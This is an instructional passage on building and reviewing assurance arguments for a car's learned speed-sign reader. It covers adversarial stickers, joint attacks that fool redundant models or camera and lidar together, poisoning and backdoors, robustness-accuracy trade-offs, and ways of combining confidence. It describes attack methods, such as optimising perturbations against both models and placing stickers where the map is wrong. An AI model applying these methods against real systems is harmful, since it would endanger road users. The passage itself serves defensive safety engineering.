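Suppose the car maker adds a backup reader and the car keeps to the lower of the two readings. As an invented example, an attacker's stickers fool the main reader on 95% of signs, and 40% of the stickers that fool the main reader also fool the backup. The backup's ordinary error rate is 1%.

both fail, measured: 0.95 × 0.40 = 38%

both fail, assuming independence: 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.95%

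Bishop calls the ratio of these two figures the dependency factor, and here it is 40. The second line is wrong because it applies the 1%, which describes ordinary signs, to the attacker's signs.

Even the 38% is too optimistic, because the attacker ignored the backup when designing the stickers. Both readers are in every customer's car, so the attacker can attack them together:

maximise over δ within the budget: the smaller of loss( h₁(x + δ), y ) and loss( h₂(x + δ), y )

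This search always targets whichever model it is further from fooling. The benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues includes a simpler joint attack that averages the predictions of four convolutional networks. It fooled the individual networks on 99.4%, 100%, 99.9% and 99.5% of the images. Its failure rates on the four networks add up to 1.2%, so it fooled all four at once on at least 98.8% of images.

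### Ensembles built to resist attack

Some researchers have tried to train models whose weaknesses differ. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, rewarded ensemble members for scoring the incorrect labels differently. Tramèr's team broke this defence and twelve others with adaptive attacks. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, trained each member to withstand adversarial features taken from the others. Their ensemble resisted transferred attacks better than earlier ensembles did, but transferred attacks are easier to resist than an attack on all the members together.

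Combining several weak defences has not worked well either. *Ensembles of Weak Defenses Are Not Strong* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) examined three combinations, two of them made up of defences designed to work together. An adaptive attacker defeated all three with small changes to the input. An attacker must satisfy more conditions to evade three detectors at once, but the number of detectors does not show how much harder that is.

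### Different sensors and shared origins

Vassilev and colleagues note that adding modalities, or types of input, does not by itself make a model more robust, even though a sticker that confuses a camera might not affect a laser sensor.

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) attacked a camera and lidar together in *Invisible for Both Camera and LiDAR*. Lidar measures distances with laser pulses, and driving software combines these measurements with camera images to detect obstacles. Because shape affects both sensors, the researchers could fool both with one object. They altered the shapes of objects such as a traffic cone until the combined system no longer detected them, then 3D-printed the results. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time, and in simulation it made a vehicle running an industry-grade driving system collide every time. Lidar would add little to the sign reader because a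 flat sticker barely changes the shape of a sign.

Components can also share weaknesses because they have a common origin. Two sign readers that start from the same pretrained network inherit its features and any backdoor in it. Evidence from language models suggests that using different suppliers does not fully solve this problem. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models made similar errors even when their companies and architectures differed.

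The same problem could affect ordinary software in the car. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are again experimenting with many versions of a program, now that language models have made them easy to write. If the models make the same mistakes, the programs will contain the same faults.

### What would support a claim of diversity

*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) advises against assuming independent failures and recommends using measured correlations where possible. It also warns that diversity can add complexity and give attackers more to attack. For two learned readers, the most direct measurement is a joint attack on both, using the car's rule for combining their readings. Report A or B on each reader separately cannot replace this test, because neither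 measures how often one sticker fools both.

Joint attacks have the same limit as any attack test, so the author also needs reasons to expect different weaknesses. One reason is a physical difference that stops the attacker's change from reaching the second component. Another is that the components were supplied separately, using different photographs, labellers and starting networks. The author can establish both from records, but needs the joint test to measure how much they help.

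### The map as a second source

The digital map is more promising than a second camera model, because a sticker on a sign does not change a stored number. Its errors are a different matter. In invented numbers, let the map overstate the limit on 1 sign in 100. As estimated earlier, attackers alter 1 sign in 1,000 and, if they know the reader's weaknesses, succeed on all of them. If their choice of sign has nothing to do with the map:

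1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1 in 100,000

This just meets the allowance for stickers. But anyone with the map can compare it with the signs and put stickers where it is wrong. If one attacked sign in ten is chosen this way, the rate becomes

1/1,000 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 11 in 100,000

which is more than G1 allows for all causes together. The reader and the map can also fail together without an attacker, for example at roadworks, where the map is out of date and the temporary sign looks unfamiliar.

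Two components cannot both fail more often than the more reliable one fails, whether or not their failures are independent, so an author can use this limit without guessing about attackers.

```
M1  GOAL: On at most 1 sign in 100,000 do the reader and
    the map both overstate the limit.
 |
 +-- M2  GOAL: The map overstates the limit on at most
 |       1 sign in 100,000.
 |         Sn1  SOLUTION: Survey of 300,000 randomly chosen
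 |              signs, no overstated limit
 |
 +-- M3  GOAL: Nobody can change the map by altering signs.
           Sn2  SOLUTION: Review of how limits enter the map
```

M2 requires a far better map than the one in the calculation, but surveyors can check it by comparing the map with the signs, without predicting what an attacker will invent. M3 keeps the survey valid afterwards. It fails if the company updates the map from the sign reader's output, because a sticker that turns a 30 into a 70 would also raise the limit in the map. The company can still let cars report disagreements, and software can lower a limit in the map at once while a person checks every increase against the road authority's records.

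## When robustness lowers ordinary accuracy

Even with a good map as a second source, the car maker has to decide which sign reader to install. Suppose that its developers have trained two candidates, one in the ordinary way and one on adversarial examples, and that tests give these invented results:

| Candidate | Ordinary signs misread | Attacked signs misread |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 1% | 95% |
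| Robust model | 4% | 40% |

These rates count any wrong label on a single image, so they are far higher than G1's 1 in 10,000, which counts only overstated limits. The standard model does better on the safety claim G2, which covers weather, light and wear, while the robust model does better on the security claim G3, which covers stickers. An author who wrote the two branches of the tree separately could pick the better model for each, and so claim a combination of safety and security that neither model provides.

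### A task where the goals conflict

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task in which no classifier can do well on both counts. In terms of the sign reader, each input is either a 30 sign (y = −1) or a 70 sign (y = +1), and it has two kinds of feature:

- One strong feature, such as the shape of the digits, equals y on 95% of signs and −y on the rest.
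- Each of d weak features, such as faint differences in texture, equals η·y plus random noise with standard deviation 1. Here η is tiny, for example 3/√d.

A single weak feature is almost useless, but averaging d of them reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 1/√d. The average is then centered three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so its sign is correct 99.9% of the time. With 10,000 weak features, η is 0.03. An attacker who can move every feature by 2η, or 0.06, can shift the average to the wrong side and reduce this classifier's accuracy to 0.1%. The same change barely affects the strong feature, which is always +1 or −1.

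After the attack, a 30 sign with a correct strong feature looks just like an ordinary 70 sign with a misleading one. No classifier can label both correctly. Misleading strong features occur on 5% of ordinary signs, so a classifier that is right on 99% of ordinary signs can be wrong on at most a fifth of them. It therefore resists the attack on at most a fifth of the other 95%, which is 19%. In general, where p is the reliability of the strong feature:

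robust accuracy ≤ p / (1 − p) × ordinary error

A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% with or without an attack. More training data would not remove the conflict between robustness and accuracy, which comes from the task itself. Tsipras's team also found that adversarial training can raise ordinary accuracy when data is scarce, especially on handwritten digits, but that this benefit fades and then reverses as the dataset grows. A small pilot study could therefore miss the loss of accuracy.

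### Natural error and boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a model's error under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of ordinary inputs that the model gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that the attacker can push across a decision boundary. The standard sign reader's 95% error under attack consists of 1% natural error and 94% boundary error, and the robust reader's 40% consists of 4% natural error and 36% boundary error.

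The split leads to a training method called TRADES, which gives each part its own term:

minimise over θ: average of [ loss( h_θ(x), y ) + β · max over δ within the budget of loss( h_θ(x + δ), h_θ(x) ) ]

The left-hand term rewards correct answers on ordinary images. The right-hand term penalises any change of answer under attack, whether or not the original answer was correct. Developers choose β, and Zhang's team measured its effect on CIFAR-10 with a PGD attack:

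| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Raising β from 0.1 to 1 increases robust accuracy by 18 points and lowers clean accuracy by about 4. Raising it from 1 to 5 increases robust accuracy by only 6 points and lowers clean accuracy by about 5. On handwritten digits, an easier task, raising β across the whole range lowered clean accuracy by a quarter of a point. The tradeoff depends on the task and the attack, so the sign reader's developers need to measure it themselves, using stickers as the attack.

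### The case that the conflict is avoidable

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that real image data does not resemble the task that Tsipras's team constructed. They measured the distance between images of different classes as the largest difference in any colour value. In CIFAR-10 the closest pair was 0.212 apart, about seven times the usual attack budget of 0.031. In photographs of house numbers the closest pair was 0.094 apart, about three times the budget, after they removed three faulty images.

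If every two classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier can be perfectly accurate even when an attacker moves each image by less than r. It picks the class nearest to the image. The moved image is still within r of its own class and more than r from any other, so the answer stays the same. In the constructed task, by contrast, the noise has no limit and the classes overlap.

This proves that a robust and accurate classifier exists, but not that anyone can train it, since the proof relies on distances to every possible image of a class. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) warns against inferring that it can be trained, and argues that robust classification needs more data than ordinary classification. Yang's team offers some evidence that training methods are partly responsible for the lost accuracy. When they added dropout, which switches off random parts of the network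 during training, to TRADES on the house numbers, clean accuracy rose from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. An ordinary network with dropout reached 96.7% clean accuracy, so the gap in clean accuracy narrowed but did not close.

Stickers weaken the argument further, because it relies on each pixel changing only slightly. A short black stroke can turn the 5 on a 50 sign into a 6. The altered 50 and a genuine 60 then look alike, so for such signs the conflict between robustness and ordinary accuracy is unavoidable.

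### What the best models achieve

These are the leading results on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 per colour value, measured with AutoAttack:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, 2020 leaderboard | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, 2018 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| TRADES, 2019 | 84.9% | 53.1% |
| Best of 2020 | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| Scaling study, 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
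| Best of 2024 | 93.6% | 75.3% |

The figures up to 2020 come from an early copy of the RobustBench leaderboard. The 2024 results come from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) and from *VanillaBench*, which found in July 2026 that the leaderboard's newest model was still from 2024.

The accuracy lost to robustness has fallen to about one point, measured against the ordinary model in the table. But the best ordinary models reach 99.5%, so the most robust model makes nearly 13 times as many mistakes on clean inputs. On ImageNet, with half the budget, the most robust model has 78.8% clean and 62.1% robust accuracy, while the best ordinary model has 91.0% clean accuracy. An assurance author should compare the robust model with the one the company would otherwise install, because an old or weak baseline makes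 the loss look small.

The progress has also required a lot of computation. Bartoldson's team used more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train their best model on 300 million artificial images. From their measurements, they predict that robust accuracy on this benchmark will level off near 90%, and that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 leading chips.

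Part of that ceiling comes from a fault in the test. The team had three of its own members look at the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled its model, and judged that 727 no longer depicted the original label. Excluding those images raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%, though the numbers are rough because so few people took part and all were on the team. In a sticker test, someone should likewise look at the successful attacks and separate out those that would also fool a driver, which are for the map to handle.

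### Rare signs can pay most of the cost

*To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) compared ordinary and adversarial training on CIFAR-10, using the same type of network. Ordinary training gave similar error rates for every class, around 7%. After adversarial training, the average error on unattacked images was 15.5%, but it was 32.8% for cats and only 6.1% for cars. Under attack, the errors were 82.4% for cats and 34.3% for cars. The dataset has the same number of images in each class, so a shortage of cat images did not cause the difference. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) found the same tendency and pointed out that an attacker can concentrate on the weakest class.

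Cho, Lee and Kim (2025) report in *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* that adversarial training performs poorly on rare classes. Their method raised accuracy under attack on those classes by 20.3 points on CIFAR-10, but by only 3.8 points on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment* (2026) reports better robustness on unbalanced data without a loss of clean accuracy, but it compares its method only with other adversarially trained models, so the method may still be less accurate on clean data than ordinary training.

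An average hides such losses, as it does with poisoning aimed at a small group of signs, so the author should report both error rates for each speed limit. *TAET* (2025) proposes a "balanced robustness" measure for unbalanced data, and *GF-Score* (2026) checks a finished model for gaps between classes without retraining or attacking it.

### The break-even point

Let q be the share of readings in which the car faces an attacked sign. The expected error rates of the two candidates are:

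standard: 0.01 × (1 − q) + 0.95 × q

robust: 0.04 × (1 − q) + 0.40 × q

The robust model costs 3 points on ordinary signs and saves 55 on attacked ones. It has the lower total if

q > 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.55) ≈ 5.2%

Few people would expect attackers to alter one sign in twenty, so on a plain count of errors the standard model wins. However, an attacker aims for the most dangerous reading. If an attacked misreading does 100 times as much harm on average as an ordinary one, the threshold becomes

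q > 0.03 / (0.03 + 100 × 0.55) ≈ 0.055%

or about 1 reading in 1,800. The earlier guess that attackers alter 1 sign in 1,000 lies between the two thresholds. At that rate, the choice turns on whether an attacked misreading does more or less than about 55 times the harm of an ordinary one.

The calculation only ranks the candidates. The robust model could rank first and still be unacceptable, because 40% is far above the 1% that G3 allows.

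### Why the attack rate is a weak input

Developers can measure ordinary error rates by driving, but nobody has a comparable sample of attacks. Yang and colleagues expect a self-driving car to meet altered signs only rarely, and worry that designers will therefore give up robustness, but they don't estimate how rarely. An absence of reports is weak evidence that attacks are rare, because a driver whose car misreads a sign may never learn why.

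The rate of attacked readings also depends on which model the company installs. Suppose 1 reading in 10,000 involves an attacked sign, so the company installs the standard model. Stickers then work on 95% of signs, which makes attacks more attractive and may push the rate above the threshold. Attackers can also choose busy roads. If they alter 1 sign in 1,000 but pick signs with ten times the average traffic, about 1 reading in 100 involves an attacked sign.

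Recording the threshold is safer than recording an estimate of how many readings attackers will affect. A reviewer may be unable to make that estimate, but can judge whether the company has good grounds for ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,800. The company can also watch for a rise in attacks, for example by investigating places where many cars disagree with the map.

### Ways out of the conflict

Combining the models or changing how the car uses them can do better than choosing one. With the invented rates, the options compare as follows:

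| Arrangement | Ordinary signs misread | Attacked signs misread | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix the two models' scores | Needs a test | Needs a test | Two models to run |
| Hand over to the map when the models disagree | At most 1% | At most 40% | Map decides on up to 5% of ordinary signs |
| Use the robust model only on the 20% of signs within easy reach | 1.6% | 40% on those signs, 95% on others | Attackers may move to the other signs |
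| Allow cruise control only where surveyors have checked the map | Unchanged | Unchanged | Fewer roads, but less harm per misreading |

**Mixing** averages the two models' scores. If the robust model has 70% of the weight and an attacker makes the standard model completely certain of the wrong label, the mixture is still right as long as the robust model's score for the correct label leads by more than 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. On an ordinary sign that the robust model misreads, a fully confident standard model can correct it if the wrong label leads by less than 0.43. Mixing therefore works well if the robust model's lead is large when it is right and small when it is wrong. According to *VanillaBench*, of 98 robust CIFAR-10 models, a mixture called MixedNUTS came closest to the best ordinary accuracy, at 4.3 points below it. An attack test has to target the mixture, not each model alone.

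If the system hands over to a fallback whenever the two models disagree, a wrong reading gets through only if both give the same wrong label, so the error rates are no higher than the lower figure in each column of the first table. The 40% figure still depends on how good the sticker test was. An attacker can also force a handover on most signs by fooling the standard model alone, so the fallback has to be safe. A map that meets M2 is a safe fallback. A message asking the driver to check the sign is much weaker, because a driver who sees one at every twentieth sign will soon ignore it.

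**Confining the robust model.** The software has to choose between the robust and standard models using something the attacker cannot alter, such as a road sign's position on the map. If it chose by whether the image looked suspicious, it would need a detector of adversarial examples, and adaptive attacks have defeated many of those. This option works better for systems with separate input channels than for cars. For example, a company could use a robust model for files from strangers and a standard one for files its own staff produce.

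**Restricting use** changes neither error rate, but it reduces the harm either kind of error can do. It is also the only one of the four options that helps when both models fail.

For the sign reader, the best of these is handing over to a checked map. Restricting cruise control to roads with such a map makes this fallback available wherever the feature works.

### Recording the trade-off

The accuracy claim and the robustness claim can weaken each other without anyone noticing, because the road test may describe the standard model and the sticker test the robust one. The sticker report may also count handovers as successes while the road-test report leaves them out, so a sign reader that hands over on 30% of ordinary signs appears to make no mistakes. Both reports should therefore give the percentages of signs read correctly, read incorrectly and handed over, which should add up to 100%.

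The team should set the limits for both claims before it compares candidates. Otherwise it can relax whichever limit its favourite model misses. The record, which the author can attach to the strategy that joins G2 and G3, might read:

```
Applies to       G2 and G3, for the same two model files
                 (hashes on record) and the same handover rule
Chosen design    Both models run; if they disagree, the map decides
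Ordinary signs   Wrong on at most 1%; map decides on at most 5%
Attacked signs   Wrong on at most 40% in the sticker test, so G3
                 fails without the map and depends on M2
Weakest limit    Both error rates for each speed limit, attached
Rejected         Standard model alone (1% and 95%)
                 Robust model alone (4% and 40%)
Break-even       Robust alone beats standard alone above 1 attacked
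                 reading in 1,800, if attacks do 100 times the harm
Reopen if        Anyone changes a model, β or the handover rule
```

The last line matters most during routine maintenance. If drivers complain about wrong readings in rain, an engineer may lower β to recover some clean accuracy. This improves the road test results but also makes the reader easier to attack, so the team has to repeat both tests.

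## Assembling and reviewing the whole argument

The author now has evidence about stickers, training data, backdoors, weekly updates and the map, and must show that together it supports G1. The results in the tree are invented. PROCESS stands for records of how people work, and OPEN marks a defeater that nobody has answered yet.

```
G1  The car acts on too high a limit at no more than 10 signs
    in 100,000.
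    CONTEXT     Cruise control works only on UK roads where
                surveyors have checked the map. The car keeps to
                the lower of the reader's limit and the map's.
    ASSUMPTION  G2 to G5 cover every cause of a wrong limit.
 |
 +-- G2  ORDINARY CAUSES account for at most 8 of the 10.
 |       TEST        Road test: 43,000 signs, no overstated limit
 |       TEST        Breakdowns of the camera and the reader
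 |
 +-- G3  EVASION: Permitted stickers account for at most 1.
 |       TEST        Outside attack: reader wrong on 40% of signs
 |       PROOF       Certificates against one small sticker,
 |                   for 60% of test signs
 |       OPEN        The claim is false unless G7 holds.
 |
 +-- G4  DATA: Poisoned images account for at most 0.5.
 |       PROCESS     Source log, limits per car and per sign
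 |       TEST        Release tests for each speed limit
 |       OPEN        Attackers may target a sign outside the tests.
 |
 +-- G5  BACKDOORS account for at most 0.5.
 |       PROCESS     The car maker trains every version itself,
 |                   from reviewed code.
 |       TEST        Backdoor scan
 |       OPEN        The scan misses some kinds of backdoor.
 |
 +-- G6  UPDATES: Every new version still meets G2 to G5.
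 |       TEST        Release gate with a fixed baseline
 |       PROCESS     Rollback drill
 |       ASSUMPTION  Retraining does not make the reader much
 |                   easier to attack.
 |       OPEN        Outsiders attacked only version 12.
 |
 +-- G7  REDUNDANCY: The map overstates the limit on at most
         1 sign in 100,000, and nobody can change it by
         altering signs.
         TEST        Survey: 300,000 signs, no overstated limit
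         PROCESS     A person checks every increase in a limit.
         OPEN        Roadworks have opened since the survey.
```

Only one entry is a proof. G4 has no proof because partition aggregation is too inaccurate to use in a car. Most of the argument relies on tests and on records of how people work.

The argument also depends on the map more than its layout suggests. If attackers alter 1 sign in 1,000, the sign reader alone could cause up to 40 wrong limits per 100,000 signs, or 100 if they choose only vulnerable signs, so G3 depends on G7. If the map were always up to date, G1 would follow from G7 alone, because the car never exceeds the map's limit. But limits can change after a survey, and at new roadworks the car may have only the sign reader. The other branches therefore stay in the argument, and a reviewer should treat them all as necessary.

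### Combining confidence

Suppose that a reviewer is 90% confident in each of the five branches about attacks, G3 to G7. Confidence that all five are true depends on how the doubts are related:

| Relation between the doubts | Confidence in all five |
|---|---|
| The branches are independent | 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 |
| No two branches are ever false together | 1 − 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 |
| The branches are all true or all false | 0.9 |

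G3 and G7 are closely linked. If G3 fails only when G7 does and the branches are otherwise independent, the five branches count as four independent ones, and the confidence is 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66.

The first two rows use rules from Assurance 2.0, a strict method for building and checking assurance arguments. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) describe it in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied both rules to part of an argument that an AI system would not help people carry out cyberattacks. That part had only seven components, but each needed 99.3% confidence for the seven together to reach 95%.

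In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) no longer recommend either rule for general use, because the results are always low near the top of a tree and hardly depend on its shape. They now choose a rule according to why the author split the claim:

- If every step in a sequence has to work, such as detecting a dangerous AI function and then taking it out of service, they multiply the confidences.
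- If two sub-claims support the same claim in different ways, they multiply the doubts. Confidences of 95% and 90% leave a doubt of 0.5%. They then multiply the resulting 99.5% by the confidence that the two are truly independent. If that is 90%, the total is also about 90%.
- If each sub-claim covers a separate part of the risk, they take an average weighted by the size of each part. Five equal parts at 0.9 give 0.9.

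The last rule is a poor fit for attacks because an attacker can change the weights. If a reviewer has 0.9 confidence in four branches and 0.4 in the backdoor branch, the equally weighted average is 0.8, but an attacker who learns of the weakness will concentrate on backdoors. For attack branches, the reviewer should report the range of possible values, as in the table, and the lowest confidence in any one branch.

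### The dispute over numbers

Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined twelve methods for calculating confidence and found that all of them can give implausible results. In one of their examples, as Bloomfield and Rushby recount it, 19 strong sub-claims hide a very weak one. In another, one sub-claim at 95% and one at 50% average 72.5%. Splitting the first into ten sub-claims at 95% raises the average to 90.9%, although nobody has learned anything new.

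Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the splitting example is contrived, since each smaller piece of evidence would deserve less confidence. Their main answer is to check the logic first. In Assurance 2.0, the sub-claims must together imply the claim above them, and the author has to resolve serious defeaters before anyone calculates a probability. The sign reader's tree needs this check because, without the map, the sticker test refutes G3. G3 would then have to be repaired, whatever the average confidence in the other branches.

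They also give one historical example for expressing risk in numbers and one against. Officials planning the Bay of Pigs invasion understood the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the failure. Before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on numerical risk estimates although engineers had serious concerns about the seals.

Eliminative argumentation replaces the percentage with a count. The author lists the reasons for doubt, called defeaters, and tries to remove them one by one. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes the notation x|y, in which x is the number of defeaters resolved and y is the number listed. If the sign reader's author has listed 12 defeaters and five remain open, the count is 7|12. This shows that work remains, but not how much it matters, because correcting a wrong date in a log counts as much as resolving the doubt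 about roadworks.

A single confidence number is also ambiguous, because 0.5 can mean either balanced evidence or almost no evidence. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) therefore records separate values for belief, disbelief and uncertainty. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such methods plausible for judging evidence but ill-suited to the reasoning built on that evidence.

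A number is most useful for asking how much harm a mistake in the argument could do. Bloomfield and Rushby give this formula:

overall risk = P(argument right) × risk if right + P(argument wrong) × risk if wrong

Suppose that the car acts on too high a limit at 1 sign in 10,000 if the argument is right, and at 1 in 1,000 if it is wrong. With 90% confidence in the argument, the overall rate is 1.9 in 10,000, nearly twice what G1 allows. With 59% confidence, it is about 4.7 in 10,000. The author can reduce the overall rate by gathering more evidence or by limiting the damage from a mistake, for example with a fast rollback. The figure of 1 in 1,000 is a guess, so the author should also show the result for worse values.

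### Published arguments as models

Few published arguments deal with attacks on learned components. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), of the British consultancy Adelard, wrote templates for autonomous systems for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. The templates cover requirements, hazard analysis, a safety monitor, a learned sensor and changes over time, and they include lists of defeaters. An author could adapt them for G2 and G6. None focuses on attacks, so G3, G4 and G5 would need new branches. The diagrams often omit the side-claims that justify each split, and Bloomfield and colleagues say a real application would have to add them. In the sign reader's tree, the missing side-claim would be the assumption that G2 to G5 cover every cause.

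TIGARS, the 2020 project on autonomous road vehicles, paid more attention to security. Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that robustness at individual images does not support a claim about the whole system, and that it may be impossible to verify some vision components against the properties that matter for a car's safety. They recommend a hazard analysis that includes security, with reviews whenever someone discovers a new threat or vulnerability. But they describe safety cases that include security as still novel, so anyone writing one has these recommendations but no established example to follow.

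*Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs* (Bueno Momcilovic, Balta and colleagues, 2024) gives two worked examples, one for language models that work with computer code and one for those that work with ordinary text. The evidence includes tests that translated code still works and filters for unusual prompts. The researchers expect some attacks to succeed, and they keep counter-claims visible in the tree, such as the possibility that attackers will find cases the filters don't cover. This is good practice, but an open counter-claim leaves the claim it challenges without full support.

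The top goal in the examples, that the system is robust to adversarial attacks, has the same fault as the bad claim about the sign reader. Accidental inputs from honest users count as attacks too, so a reviewer cannot tell which attacker the filters have to stop. The examples also exclude models that developers train further on new data, so they cannot serve as a template for G6.

### Recording doubts on cards

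An OPEN entry in a tree is too short to explain a doubt. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, propose a standard form, which they developed from a review of 46 papers. A card for the roadworks defeater might read as follows, with invented details:

```
DEFEATER  MAP-03, version 2                        Status: OPEN
What      Challenges G7: roadworks that opened after the survey
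          can have lower limits than the map shows.
Why       The survey measured the map on one date. At these signs
          only the reader protects against a wrong limit.
Who       A road engineer from outside the development team
When      From the day roadworks open until the map changes
Where     Temporary signs on all roads in the survey
How       Daily notices from road authorities update the map.
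          Limitation: contractors may start without notice.
Residual  Unannounced roadworks with an altered sign
```

The status can also be "mitigated" or "residual", meaning that some risk remains. Gohar's group illustrate the form with a drone that must avoid other aircraft. Its sensors can give conflicting readings when something partly blocks the view or radar picks up clutter. The remedy on the card is to keep the camera from pointing too close to the sun. This does nothing about radar clutter, and some drones can't do it. A reviewer can see the mismatch because the card puts the cause next to the remedy.

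The evidence for the cards is still thin because the researchers discuss only two case studies and have not yet studied how other people use them. They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a company lists easy doubts and leaves out serious ones. Filling in a card does not prevent this, so reviewers should write some of the cards themselves.

### A reviewer's questions

A reviewer can save time by starting with faults that would make the rest of the argument irrelevant.

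1. *What result would prove the top claim false?* An argument that names no attacker has no answer.

2. *Do the branches cover every cause?* G3 leaves out posters, so the author has to show that the map protects the car from those too.

3. *Do the words keep their meaning, and does any branch support itself?* Both checks appear on a list by Barrett's group. In the sticker report, "wrong" means any wrong label, while G3 counts only limits that are too high. A map that the company updates from the reader's output would fail the second check.

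4. *Does the evidence describe what is in the car?* The hashes should match. A certificate quoted without its radius or sticker size is another warning sign.

5. *Who attacked the reader?* If only the developers did, the result is weak, as it was for the thirteen defences that Tramèr's team broke.

6. *Does the author offer a failed search as proof of absence?* If the evidence is a clean backdoor scan, the author should claim only that a backdoor is less likely.

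7. *Which open defeater would damage the most branches?* For the sign reader it is the one about roadworks, which challenges the map and therefore G3 as well. Barrett and colleagues suggest also weighing how likely each defeater is to be true and how much work it would take to resolve.

Barrett's group recommend repeating such challenges, first within the team, then with experts elsewhere in the company, and finally with outsiders. They cite an external review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. Someone involved said the reviewers found it partly because they had no strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

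### When a sub-claim fails

In Assurance 2.0, when a claim loses its support, so does every claim above it, up to the top. The author therefore can't leave G7 open and still assert G1. Suppose a new survey checks 310,000 signs, of which 10,000 are at roadworks, and finds 12 overstated limits in the map. The 95% upper confidence bound on the true rate is about 6 in 100,000, so the team has not shown that G7 is true.

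One response is to weaken the claim, since Barrett's group point out that an author can often be more confident in a weaker one. For example, the road test of 43,000 signs gives 95% confidence in a rate below 1 in 14,000, or 99% confidence in a rate below 1 in 9,300. But the second rate is higher than G2 allows. The same problem arises with the map. If the author rewrites G7 to allow 6 errors in 100,000, attackers could aim for exactly those signs, and G7 would no longer support G3, which allows only 1. Rewriting G3 to cover only small stickers would not stop attackers from using large ones. Weakening a claim works only if another branch covers what the author has removed.

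Restricting the use can solve this. If all 12 errors were at roadworks, the other 300,000 signs still support G7. The company could stop the cruise control from using speed limits at roadworks, but it would then need evidence that the car identifies roadworks in time. Because the team chose this restriction after seeing the errors, it should also check the result on a fresh sample of signs.

If the errors are scattered over ordinary roads, no such boundary exists. G7 is then unsupported, the reader still fails on 40% of attacked signs, and the company should not let the car set its speed from either source. The car could still show the limit to the driver, but that use needs its own argument.
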